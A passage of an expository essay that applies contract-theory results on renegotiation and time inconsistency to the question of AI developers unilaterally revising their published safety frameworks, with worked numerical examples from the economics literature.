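# Renegotiation-proofness and the unilateral revision of AI developers' public commitments

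## Commitments, contracts and the safety frameworks of AI developers

A promise is useful because it binds its maker later, when the maker may want to be free of it. Economists call this the commitment problem. In contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agreements, a contract is renegotiation-proof if its parties will never all want to replace it with another. A contract that fails this test is weak, however strongly it is worded, because anyone who foresees the change will trust the promise less from the start.

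The companies that build the most capable AI models face a version of the same problem. Since 2023, a number of them have published policies on catastrophic risk, generally called safety frameworks, under names such as Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework and Frontier Safety Framework. In these frameworks, developers promise precautions that are easy to follow while models are weak but may become very burdensome once models are strong, in some cases requiring a developer to halt its own work. The developers also keep the power to revise the frameworks.

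### Some terms

A commitment is a step someone takes now to remove a later choice or make it less attractive. For example, a smoker who wants to quit might give a friend £500 to keep if the smoker lapses. A commitment is credible if other people have good reason to expect the person who made it to carry it out. A parent's threat to cancel a family holiday that is already paid for is not very credible, because the parent would lose the holiday too.

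Economists use "ex ante" for the time before a promise is made and "ex post" for the time after circumstances or actions have made it burdensome to keep. Someone who agrees in March to help a friend move house in June may be happy with the arrangement ex ante but regret it ex post, when moving day turns out to be very hot.

Most promises in economic theory are made to a counterparty, whose consent the promisor needs to change them. A tenant, for example, cannot lower the rent without the landlord's consent. Parties renegotiate a contract when they all agree to replace it with another, as when a homeowner and a builder agree to finish a kitchen a month late at a lower price. No party has a reason to refuse a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

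Renegotiating a contract usually makes sense ex post, but the prospect of it can weaken the contract's incentives ex ante. Suppose a kitchen renovation contract carries a penalty for lateness so large that it would bankrupt the builder. The penalty should make the builder hurry. But once the work is late, enforcing the penalty would leave the homeowner with half a kitchen and nobody to finish it, so both sides would rather drop it. A builder who expects this has less reason to hurry. Contract theorists have worked out formally when such renegotiation undoes a contract.

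### Time inconsistency

A single decision-maker with no contract can have the same problem. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that always picks the best policy for its current situation can end up worse off, by its own standards, than one that has to follow a rule. For example, society would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, the best policy is to pay for dams and levees. People know this, so they build there and the government pays to protect them.

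Suppose a house on the plain is worth 10 to its owner if it stays dry and −10 if it floods, and levees cost the public 15 per house. The total is 0 with no houses, 10 − 15 = −5 per house with levees, and −10 per house without them. Once the houses are up, the government builds the levees because −5 is better than −10. Owners who expect this build, because each stands to gain 10, and society ends up with −5 per house instead of 0. If the government could credibly rule out levees, nobody would build on the plain, so it would never have to refuse them.

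In Kydland and Prescott's analysis, the problem arises because people act early on their expectations of later policy. A policymaker who chooses afresh later has no reason to consider how those expectations affected people's actions, since the actions are already in the past. They said explicitly that this happens even though their policymaker is not short-sighted and weighs the whole future correctly. Stokey (2003) pointed out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem appears even in a society of identical households, where no interest groups are in conflict.

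A developer's promise to stop if its models become too dangerous is somewhat similar. Part of the promise's value to the developer, when it is made, comes from how others will respond to it. Cautious researchers may take jobs there, legislators may hold off on regulating, and rivals may publish promises of their own. By the time a dangerous model exists, much of that has already happened, but the developer has yet to bear the cost of stopping. The analogy is imperfect because the government on the flood plain knows from the start everything it will know later, whereas an AI developer learns as it goes and may sincerely come to think the original promise was a mistake.

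### Where safety frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. It had developed the policy with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Later that month METR, then called ARC Evals, published a general template, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It asked each developer to specify the capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections it would then need, the tests that would give early warning, and whether it was prepared to pause. It also asked for accountability, including some assurance that changes to the policy would not happen "in a rushed or opaque way". METR therefore anticipated amendments from the start, and asked developers to make them carefully and openly, a much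 weaker requirement than getting someone else's consent.

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, gave the fullest account of its logic in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. In his worked example, the "if" is a model that could coach a malicious person through producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon with a substantial chance of success. Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10 percent, and pictures someone with a college education but no deep expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help,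 and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep a copy, which in practice means pausing development before a model reaches that capability.

Karnofsky favored conditional commitments partly because people who disagree about the future can support the same text. Those who expect dangerous models soon can expect early safeguards, while those who expect them late or never have agreed to little more than testing. But a developer gives up least by making a conditional promise when it thinks the condition will stay false for years, so outsiders can infer little from its willingness to sign about what it will do when the condition comes true. For Anthropic, the wait was short. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, it activated a stricter tier of protections because, as Zhang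 and colleagues note, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold.

Karnofsky has since moved to Anthropic, where he works on the design of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky*.

### What a framework contains

Governments took up the idea in May 2024, when Britain and South Korea secured promises from sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies, which include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each also promised, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds it had set. Four more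 companies joined later.

At the most recent count, in December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework. Zhang and colleagues say the other eight failed to honour their commitment. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives two of them some credit, because IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The remaining six were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

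The twelve documents differ a lot in length and strictness but have a similar structure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024; December 2025 edition) counts how many contain each part.

| Part | What the developer settles in it | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Which abilities call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often to test models | 9 |
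| Deployment safeguards | How to stop users getting dangerous help | 12 |
| Security of model weights | How to protect the trained model from theft | 11 |
| Halting deployment | When to hold back a release | 9 |
| Halting development | When to stop training | 8 |
| Updating | How the document itself may change | 12 |

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. Developers measure a model's abilities with tests called evaluations. Naver, the South Korean internet company, aims to run them every quarter, and sooner if performance has risen sixfold. One kind of safeguard limits what users can get out of a model, for example by training it to refuse or by monitoring requests. The other protects the weights, the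 numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has the weights can remove the refusals.

A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models until the safeguards are ready. Keeping it would cost a developer more than keeping any other commitment in its framework. METR's count records whether a framework has such a clause, but not how strong the clause is. Microsoft stated that it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. METR also counts NVIDIA, based on a reference to mechanisms for pausing development "when necessary". At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on release and may accept whatever risk remains.

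All twelve developers say something about updating their frameworks, but only eight say when they would stop training. In the three update procedures described here, outsiders can at most advise. Under a version of Anthropic's framework that it has since replaced, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer would propose changes and the board would approve them, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to help oversee the company. Anthropic would publish the new text before it took effect and log the differences. OpenAI describes its framework as "a living document" and sends proposed changes through an internal safety group to its leadership. Magic, a small developer of coding models, requires approval from its board, with input from outside advisers.

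### Breaking a promise, escaping it and rewriting it

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model above a certain threshold without a certain safeguard. It now has such a model but not the safeguard, and it wants to release the model. It can do so in three ways, which people often conflate in public arguments about these companies.

A developer can break its promise by releasing a model while the text still forbids the release. A breach leaves the text unchanged, so anyone who learns the facts can hold the developer to it. The eight signatories without a framework are an easy case because the date they gave has passed.

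A developer can include an escape clause in its original promise, stating when it need not keep the promise. The Carnegie Endowment paper suggests one for when a rival not bound by the commitments is close to building more capable models. METR had earlier proposed a more demanding version, under which a developer could continue scaling if it believed that other developers' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Readers of a promise with an escape clause know in advance roughly what it is worth, because the exception and its conditions are written into it.

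A developer can also change the text of its framework and release the model under the new version. This is unilateral revision, in which the promisor alters the promise without anyone else's consent. The developer is in full compliance with its framework on the day of release, so an auditor who checks its conduct against the current document will find nothing wrong. Someone has to compare versions to find the change, and there can be many. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, beginning in September 2023, and dates four of them between February and May 2026. Many edits are trivial, but some are material changes, meaning revisions that alter what a commitment requires, of whom, when or how strongly, such as Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026.

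Revising a commitment is not deceptive if the developer announced from the start that the text would change, as the Seoul signatories did jointly. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, they note that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and undertake to explain any such change publicly, with reasons. But a right to amend for any reason is in effect an unconditional escape clause, and a reader cannot work out in advance what a promise is worth if exceptions can be added later. Forbidding amendment would be a poor remedy. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the tests and safeguards then in use could look ill-conceived within a year or two, and nobody gains from making a developer keep running a useless test. When the developer supplies the reasons for every change, it is hard for an outsider to tell whether it is correcting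 a commitment or retreating from it.

### Who is the other party?

In an ordinary contract, the counterparty does much of the sorting between justified and self-serving revisions, because it can refuse them. A landlord, for example, can reject a tenant's argument for paying less rent. It is less clear who could refuse an AI developer's revision of its public commitments.

A published framework is most obviously addressed to the public, but the public signed nothing and gave nothing in return, and the developer can revise the framework without its agreement. Most of what these documents contain is therefore a pledge, a public promise made to no particular party who could enforce it. The British and South Korean governments are closer to being counterparties because they secured and announced the Seoul commitments. However, the companies called those commitments voluntary, and they owe only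 an explanation when their approach changes. Employees, investors and customers may have relied on a framework when they chose to work for, invest in or buy from the developer. If they dislike a revision, they can harm the developer by leaving, but they cannot block the change.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still describes most AI risk management as voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million. Zhang and colleagues report that a similar New York statute takes effect in January 2027. Such laws give the state some of the powers of a counterparty, because it can fine a developer for breaching the framework in force, but the developer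 still writes that framework.

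## Why two parties rewrite a contract they both signed

The other party's power to refuse a change protects a promise only if that party will want to refuse. Often both parties come to want the change, as with the penalty for the late kitchen.

A clause that forbids changes does not stop the parties from rewriting the contract, because they can agree to delete that clause too. Courts also generally refuse to enforce such clauses. *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) cites a 1919 New York case in which Justice Cardozo struck one down, writing, "Those who make a contract, may unmake it."

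### An incentive that outlives its purpose

Fudenberg and Tirole (1990), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, analysed the problem for a principal who hires an agent to carry out a project. The principal can see whether the project succeeds but not how hard the agent works. The principal is risk-neutral and cares only about the average cost of wages, while the agent is risk-averse and would accept a lower average wage if it were certain.

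The parties sign a contract, and the agent then decides whether to work. Next, the principal may offer a new contract, which the agent can accept or refuse. No one learns whether the project succeeded until after that. In real employment, years can pass between the agent's decision and the outcome, as when an executive chooses a project that will not show profits for five years.

Suppose the agent's utility, a measure of how much the agent values a wage, is the square root of that wage. A guaranteed wage of 100 gives a utility of 10. A coin toss between wages of 0 and 400 gives the same utility on average, but costs the principal twice as much on average. Working lowers the agent's utility by 2. The project succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.4 otherwise, and the agent could get a utility of 10 from another job.

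The principal wants the agent to accept the job and to work, at the lowest cost. Work raises the chance of success by 0.4, so the agent will work only if success brings at least 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 more units of utility than failure. The agent also needs an average utility of 12, to cover the effort and match the other job. Utilities of 13 after success and 8 after failure exactly meet both conditions, since they differ by 5 and average 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12. Squaring them gives wages of 169 and 64, so the principal expects to pay 0.8 × 169 + 0.2 × 64 = 148.

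A guaranteed wage of 144 would also give the agent a utility of 12. The principal pays 4 more than that on average because the agent dislikes risk but has to bear some to have a reason to work. Once the work is done, the risk is no longer needed. Both parties would then agree to replace the contract with a guaranteed wage of 145, which raises the agent's utility from pay from 12 to about 12.04 and saves the principal 3 on average.

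An agent who foresees the flat wage does not work, because it arrives either way.

| Contract | Agent's utility if working | Agent's utility if not working | Average wage if the agent works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 169 for success, 64 for failure | 10 | 10 | 148 |
| Flat wage of 145 | 10.04 | 12.04 | 145 |
| Flat wage of 100 | 8 | 10 | 100 |

In a 1988 working paper of the same title, Fudenberg and Tirole prove that no contract avoids this problem. If the principal is certain that the agent has worked, the only contract the two would not rewrite is a flat wage, which gives the agent no reason to work. So no contract in their model can make the agent work with certainty.

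*Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) gives a more familiar example. A teacher announces a test for Tuesday so that the pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday the pupils have studied, and both they and the teacher, who would have to mark the papers, would rather cancel the test. Pupils who expect the cancellation may not study.

### Why the agent works only some of the time

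The agent may still work. Suppose the principal believed that the agent had not worked. The principal would then offer to replace the incentive contract with a flat wage of 100. An agent who had not worked would find the two equally good, and the flat wage would cost the principal less on average. An agent who had worked would refuse the offer and keep the incentive contract. Working would then leave the agent as well off as not working, so the principal could not be sure that the agent had not worked.

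In equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given what the other does, the agent therefore works with some probability between zero and one. The incentive contract stays in place because the principal does not know whether the agent worked. A principal who offers everyone a flat 145 also pays it to agents who did not work and would have accepted 100.

Fudenberg and Tirole's best contract lets the agent choose between a safe wage and a risky one after the effort decision. In the example, an agent who did not work takes the flat wage of 100, and an agent who worked takes the contract that pays 169 for success and 64 for failure. The principal can try to improve on this by making the risky option slightly safer, paying 167.70 for success and 67.24 for failure. An agent who worked is as well off as before, and the principal saves 0.39 on average. But agents who did not work would now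 prefer the risky option to the flat 100, so the principal has to raise the flat wage to 102.01 to keep them choosing it.

Whether the change pays depends on how many agents worked. With 95 workers in every 100, the principal saves about 37 on them and pays about 10 more to the rest, so the contract will not survive. With 80 workers in every 100, the principal saves about 31 and pays about 40 more, and leaves the contract alone. Repeating the calculation for smaller and smaller changes puts the limit at five agents in six. The general condition is

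x ÷ (1 − x) ≤ (p − q) × m₀ ÷ [p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₂)],

where x is the probability that the agent works, and p and q are the chances of success with and without work. The m terms are what one more unit of utility would cost the principal in the flat wage (m₀), after success (m₁) and after failure (m₂). With square-root utility each of these is twice the utility level, which gives (0.4 × 20) ÷ (0.16 × 10) = 5, and hence x = 5/6.

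The principal bears the whole cost of the possibility of renegotiation. Suppose success is worth 1,000 to the principal and failure is worth nothing. If the principal could promise never to renegotiate, it would expect 800 in revenue and 148 in wages, for a profit of 652. With renegotiation possible, expected revenue falls to about 733 and wages to 140, for a profit of 593. The agent's utility is 10 in both cases. The principal would therefore pay up to 59 in advance to be unable to renegotiate, even though renegotiating would look like a saving when the time came.

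Fudenberg and Tirole show that employees need not decide at random whether to work. Nearly the same result arises if they differ slightly in how much they dislike effort and the employer cannot see the difference. In that case, only those who dislike it least work.

Paying more than necessary can raise the limit, because a richer agent may want insurance less. In the example, giving the agent one extra unit of utility raises the probability of work from 83 to 85 percent but raises the expected wage bill from 140 to 165. Overpaying is worthwhile only if work adds more than 1,728 to the principal's expected revenue. Fudenberg and Tirole find that for some other attitudes to risk, overpaying is never worthwhile.

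The result also depends on who proposes the new contract. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, reports that the original incentive contract can survive in later models by Ma (1994) and Matthews (1995), where the agent makes the offer. This is probably because an agent who has not worked gains the most from a safe wage, so asking for one looks suspicious. Ma's model also has other equilibria, so it shows only that incentives may survive.

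Fudenberg and Tirole offered what they called a casual impression of executive pay as evidence that real contracts fit the theory. In 1980, 83 of the 100 largest American corporations had stock option plans, which let executives choose when to cash in and so how much risk to carry. Only 14 had plans that restricted the sale of shares. This is consistent with a menu of safe and risky pay, but taxes or convenience could also explain it.

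### What "renegotiation-proof" means

The example gives a precise meaning to the term. Let x again be the probability that the agent has worked, as the principal sees it. A contract c that gives the agent the intended incentives is renegotiation-proof at x if no alternative contract c′ meets all of these conditions:

- An agent who worked does at least as well under c′ as under c, and so does an agent who did not.
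- Each of them prefers the option in c′ that the principal intends for them.
- The principal expects to pay less, so that M(c′, x) < M(c, x), where M is x times the average pay of an agent who worked plus (1 − x) times the average pay of one who did not.

Whether a contract is renegotiation-proof depends on both its terms and the principal's belief about how many agents worked. The same menu is renegotiation-proof if the principal thinks 80 percent of agents worked, but not if the principal thinks 95 percent did.

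Economists usually study only renegotiation-proof contracts, and they justify this with the renegotiation-proofness principle. *The Renegotiation-Proofness Principle and Costly Renegotiation* (Brennan and Watson, 2013) states that any payoffs that parties can reach when renegotiation is possible are also achievable with a contract that they do not renegotiate in equilibrium. The reasoning is that if the parties sign contract A and later replace it with B, the principal could have offered B at the start. B must be renegotiation-proof, because if some contract C improved on it, the principal would have replaced A with C instead.

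The possibility of renegotiation therefore limits the contracts that parties can usefully sign, so it cannot make them better off. Dewatripont and Maskin reach the same conclusion by noting that the parties could have written any helpful revision they foresaw into the original contract.

The short argument assumes that the principal makes all the offers, and Brennan and Watson note that the principle fails in some settings. They also prove that, even in those settings, a contract can secure a wider range of outcomes when renegotiation is more costly. Parties may therefore gain by making their agreement slow or expensive to change, even though they will regret it later.

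The principle is also consistent with parties rewriting their contracts. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the principal can get the same result by offering only the risky contract at first and adding the safe wage after the agent has chosen whether to work. Agents who did not work would then trade the risky contract for the safe wage, as everyone had expected. So a revision alone is not evidence that the original terms had no influence.

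The definition above assumes a known renegotiation procedure, in which the principal makes one offer. Neeman and Pavlov (2013), in *Ex post renegotiation-proof mechanism design*, looked for contracts that would survive any procedure. They require that no Pareto improvement on the outcome exists, and that nobody can gain by departing from the intended behaviour and then renegotiating the result. One of their examples shows why both conditions matter. A seller values an object at 1, and a buyer values it at either 2 or 0. Under the contract, the buyer announces a value and then either buys at a price of 1.5 or walks away and pays nothing. If the buyer is truthful, the outcome is always efficient. But a buyer with a value of 2 can announce 0, avoid the sale at 1.5, and then offer the seller 1.2. The seller prefers 1.2 to keeping the object, so the buyer saves 0.3 by lying.

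Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992), in *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, gave "renegotiation-proof" two precise meanings and found that the choice between them mattered a great deal. In an example they take from Tirole, a seller must spend 1.2 on a good before anyone knows whether the buyer will value it at 1 or 2, with equal probability. A buyer who values it at 1 will not pay more than that, so no single price can cover the seller's investment. Prices of 0.9 for the low-value buyer and 1.7 for the high-value buyer would cover it, because they average 1.3. But no court can observe the buyer's value, so the contract needs a threat to deter a high-value buyer from claiming the lower price, and the obvious threat is that the sale falls through.

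Under the stricter meaning, a contract is renegotiation-proof only if every course of events, including those that follow a lie, ends efficiently. That rules out the threat, since the parties would always negotiate a sale in the end. Rubinstein and Wolinsky prove that only contracts with a single price then qualify, so the seller does not invest. Their other meaning allows for the time renegotiation takes. If it takes a day, a contract qualifies as long as no deal available a day later would be better for both sides than carrying on. The parties can now use delay as a penalty, because they cannot recover a lost day. Prices of 0.9 and 1.7 become possible again, along with almost everything that was possible without renegotiation.

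Gretschko and Wambach (2018), in *Contract Design with Limited Commitment*, object to Neeman and Pavlov's version for a different reason. Under that version, a contract can fail because both parties prefer an alternative, even if they would soon abandon the alternative too. Gretschko and Wambach require a contract to withstand only alternatives that are themselves renegotiation-proof, and some inefficient contracts pass this test. The meaning of "renegotiation-proof" therefore depends on assumptions about how the parties would rewrite the contract, how long it would take them and what they could do next.

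### When a party reveals too much too early

In the wage example, the parties are tempted to renegotiate because of an action that nobody can undo. Private information can also tempt them. Dewatripont and Maskin consider a firm that buys insurance against a bad market. Only the firm learns whether its market is good or bad, but the insurer can see how many people the firm employs in each of two years.

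The best contract deters false claims by paying out only if the firm employs inefficiently few people in both years. Cutting jobs hurts a firm more when its market is good, so only a firm in a bad market will do it. But once the firm makes the first year's cuts, the insurer knows that its market is bad. The cuts planned for the second year then serve no purpose, and both sides gain if the firm keeps more staff. A firm in a good market can foresee this, and may find it worthwhile to understaff for just one year to collect the insurance.

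The parties can avoid the problem by having the firm employ the same number in the first year whatever its market, so that the insurer learns nothing. They can also set employment in the second year at the efficient level, so that there is nothing to renegotiate. Dewatripont and Maskin show that a mixture is often better, in which firms in good markets sometimes imitate firms in bad ones. Let β be the probability of imitation. The insurer will leave the contract alone if

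p₂ × β × (θ₂ − θ₁) × f ≥ p₁ × (θ₁ × f − w),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of a bad and a good market, θ₁ and θ₂ are the firm's profitability in each, f is the output of one more worker in the second year and w is that worker's wage. The right-hand side is the gain from undoing one job cut at a firm in a bad market. The left-hand side is what the insurer would have to concede to the imitators to keep them from claiming the improved terms as well. Here too the contract survives because the party who would propose the change does not know enough.

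Mathias Dewatripont had developed the idea in a 1989 study of labour contracts, and *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) applied it to a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer values the good. Suppose a machine costs nothing to make, and the buyer values it at either 10 or 4 and can buy it this year or next. If the higher value is likely enough, the seller would like a contract that fixes the price at 10 for both years. But a buyer who refuses this year appears to have the lower value, and both sides then gain by cutting the price to 4. If buyers with the higher value count a gain next year as worth 90 percent of a gain today, waiting is worth 0.9 × (10 − 4) = 5.4 to them, so the seller can charge at most 4.6 this year if all of them are to buy at once. The seller can do better if some of them wait, because a refusal is then weaker evidence of a low value.

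The seller in this example competes with their own later price cuts, a problem economists associate with Ronald Coase. Hart and Tirole found that if the parties can renegotiate, the best long-term contract leads to an outcome that closely resembles the one where the seller cannot commit to future prices at all.

If information leads parties to renegotiate, they may prefer to have less of it. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that the insurer and the firm can gain by not setting up a system to monitor employment in the first year. They can also gain from rigidity. If the firm could not adjust its workforce between years, and conditions were the same in both, the original contract would not be renegotiated. Rigidity is a disadvantage, however, when the parties expect to learn something relevant after the first year.

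The parties could also agree to forfeit a large sum to an outsider if they ever renegotiate. Dewatripont and Maskin doubt that this would work, because the parties could pay the outsider a smaller sum to waive the penalty, and would want to whenever the contract called for something wasteful. The arrangement would help only if the outsider had a reputation for refusing such payments.

A shortage of money can also prevent renegotiation, without relying on anyone's integrity. Dewatripont and Maskin describe a lender who cannot tell good projects from bad ones. A bad project needs a loan of 1 in each of two years and returns, say, 1.5 at the end, so it is not worth starting. But after the first year, the first loan is already spent, so it makes sense to lend another 1 to get back 1.5. Entrepreneurs with bad projects know this, so they apply for loans. A lender who has no money left for a second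 loan deters them, provided that other lenders know too little about the project to step in cheaply. This also discourages good projects that are slow to pay off.

### Contracts that cannot foresee everything

In all of these examples, the parties could have listed every relevant event in advance. Real contracts leave gaps, and renegotiation can then be useful. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, studied a buyer and a seller who agree today to trade one item later. They do not yet know what the item will be worth to the buyer or what it will cost the seller. Both will learn the value and the cost before they trade, but a court never will.

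The ideal contract would state a price for every possible situation, but Hart and Moore explain in a 1985 draft why the parties cannot write one. Value and cost may depend on conditions in related markets, exchange rates, a strike in the industry or the threat of war in the Middle East. The parties cannot think of all such factors in advance, and they may not know how the ones they do foresee would affect them. At most, they can set one payment if they trade and another if they do not, perhaps with rules for changing these later.

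Suppose the contract sets a price of 10 and no payment without a sale. If the item turns out to be worth 8 to the buyer and to cost the seller 5, the buyer will refuse to pay 10, and the parties will lose a joint gain of 3. In Hart and Moore's model, when neither side can prove which messages the other has received, the seller lowers the price to 8 and the trade goes ahead. If the value is 15 and the cost 12, the seller would refuse to sell at 10, so the buyer raises the price to 12. With renegotiation, the parties trade whenever the item is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller.

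Revision can also discourage investment. At a price of 8, the buyer gains nothing from the trade, so a buyer who had to spend money beforehand to use the item, for example by adapting a factory to it, might not have done so. The buyer and seller would like to protect such investments by limiting later revisions, but Hart and Moore conclude that the parties' freedom to tear up the contract leaves little room for this.

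Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (1994) were more hopeful in *Renegotiation Design With Unverifiable Information*. They found that parties can typically get both efficient investment and the best sharing of risk if the original contract sets what happens when renegotiation fails and gives one side all the bargaining power. Ordinary terms can achieve this, such as a right to insist on delivery and penalties for delay.

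The two strands of theory are compatible because they concern different reasons for renegotiating. In the wage example, neither party learns anything new about the project between signing and rewriting. Both knew from the start that the risk would be pointless once the work was done, and rewriting the contract only destroys the incentive. Hart and Moore's buyer and seller rewrite their contract because they have learned something they could not have put into it. Safety frameworks have gaps that developers could not have filled in advance, which is why Karnofsky warns about outdated tests. But they also contain precautions whose burden developers could foresee.

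### Making the offer too expensive

For three decades economists generally took Fudenberg and Tirole's result to mean that parties who can renegotiate must settle for weaker incentives. More recent work suggests that they can sometimes avoid this by changing how they communicate. Evans (2012), in *Mechanism Design With Renegotiation and Costly Messages*, assumed that sending a formal message under the contract has a small cost. Under fairly mild conditions, renegotiation then places almost no limit on the efficient outcomes the parties can reach. They can agree to cancel a wasteful penalty but cannot recover the cost of a message already sent.

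Attar and colleagues, in a Toulouse School of Economics working paper, recover the full-commitment outcome, in which the agent works with certainty, in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. Their contract lets the agent privately report that the principal has made a new offer before answering it. A report triggers a coin toss that only the agent sees, and the terms of the original contract get better or worse depending on the result.

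In the wage example, suppose the agent has worked and the principal offers a flat wage of 145. The agent reports the offer, and a coin toss determines what the original contract now pays. If the coin lands heads, the contract pays only 121 for success and 36 for failure, so the agent accepts the flat wage. If it lands tails, the contract pays 225 for success and 100 for failure, an average of 200, so the agent refuses the flat wage. The principal was trying to save 3, but the offer raises the expected wage bill from 148 to (145 + 200) ÷ 2 = 172.5. With these numbers, any other offer that the agent might accept would also cost the principal more than 148, so the principal makes none. An agent who expects no flat wage gains nothing by not working, and a small change to the payments makes working strictly better.

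The principal must not see the report or the coin, because an offer that depended on them could avoid the penalty. But a court must see both to check that the principal paid the right wage. The contract therefore keeps them secret during renegotiation and discloses them only if the original contract stays in force. Attar and colleagues show how to do this with a program on a blockchain, a shared public record. The agent records an encoded message that nobody can read or alter, then later decodes it in public. They had reached the same result in *Mediated Renegotiation* (2025), part of the school's 2024 series, where they noted that the law already protects a party's right to seek advice before signing a changed contract.

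This result contradicts the idea that renegotiation always weakens incentives, but it depends on several assumptions. The agent's pay must be able to rise and fall far enough for the lottery to be a deterrent. The agent must have time to report an offer before answering it. The parties can hold only one contract at a time, although a modified version of the scheme can handle offers that add to the original contract. The main result covers any fixed number of rounds of renegotiation. For talks that could go on indefinitely, Attar and colleagues show only that the full-commitment outcome is one possible equilibrium. They present a mathematical result and a demonstration program, but report no trial with real employers and employees.

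The scheme also needs the original contract to stay in force until both sides agree to replace it. The agent can punish the principal for making a new offer only because the agent can still use the better terms in the original contract. Attar and colleagues note that their method does not generally carry over to settings where one party can withdraw a contract alone, because the new offer then removes the old contract before the agent can use it. An AI developer that revises its own framework is closer to that setting.

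## Contracts meant to influence outsiders

A lateness penalty in a kitchen contract is meant to influence the builder, who signs it, but some contracts are meant to influence an outsider. A firm might promise its workers a payment if it ever has to share its market, mainly to deter a rival who hears of the deal from entering. Fulghieri and Nagarajan (1992), in *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments*, trace the idea to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work, and economists have since applied it to managers' pay, corporate debt and trade policy. A developer that publishes a safety framework may similarly hope to change what rivals, legislators or future employees do. But the parties to such a contract can still rewrite it once the outsider has acted.

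### Keeping a rival out

Suppose an incumbent firm earns 10 from a market it has to itself, and a rival is deciding whether to enter. If the rival enters, the incumbent can share the market at ordinary prices, which gives the incumbent 5 and the rival 3. Or it can start a price war, which gives the incumbent 2 and costs the rival 1. The incumbent would like the rival to expect a price war, but after entry it earns more by sharing the market. The rival knows this and enters.

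Now suppose the incumbent first signs a contract promising its workers 4 if it ever accommodates a rival. Accommodation would leave it with 1, so it would rather fight and keep 2. If the contract holds, the rival stays out, and the incumbent earns 10 and pays the workers nothing.

| Outcome | Rival | Incumbent with no contract | Incumbent if accommodating costs it 4 | Incumbent if accommodating costs it 1 |
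|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rival enters, incumbent accommodates | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Rival enters, incumbent fights | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the rival enters anyway, the incumbent would rather fight than pay the workers 4, so the workers would get nothing. If they agree to take 1 instead, the incumbent accommodates and keeps 4 instead of the 2 it would get by fighting, and the workers get 1 instead of nothing. A rival that foresees this enters and earns 3. The incumbent ends up with less than the 5 it would have had without a contract, unless the workers gave it something in return when they signed.

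A larger penalty does not help. If the incumbent owed the workers 400 for accommodating, the workers would still get nothing from a price war, and accommodation would still be worth 3 more to the incumbent than fighting, before any payment. Both sides would be better off agreeing to a payment between 0 and 3 instead of the penalty.

Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, concluded that a labour contract is useless for deterring entry if the incumbent firm and its workers have the same information.

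Fulghieri and Nagarajan found the same for debt. A firm with large debts may compete more aggressively, because its shareholders keep the profits if the market is good while its lenders bear much of the loss if the market is bad. A competitor that sees the debt may cut its own output. But the aggressive strategy lowers the combined value of the firm to its shareholders and lenders, so both gain if the firm buys back the debt just before it decides how much to produce. The firm waits until then because the competitor would notice an earlier repurchase. A competitor that expects the repurchase ignores the debt, so neither firm issues debt if doing so costs anything. Fulghieri and Nagarajan contrast this with building extra capacity, which a firm cannot undo simply by agreement with another party.

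### When the workers suspect the firm

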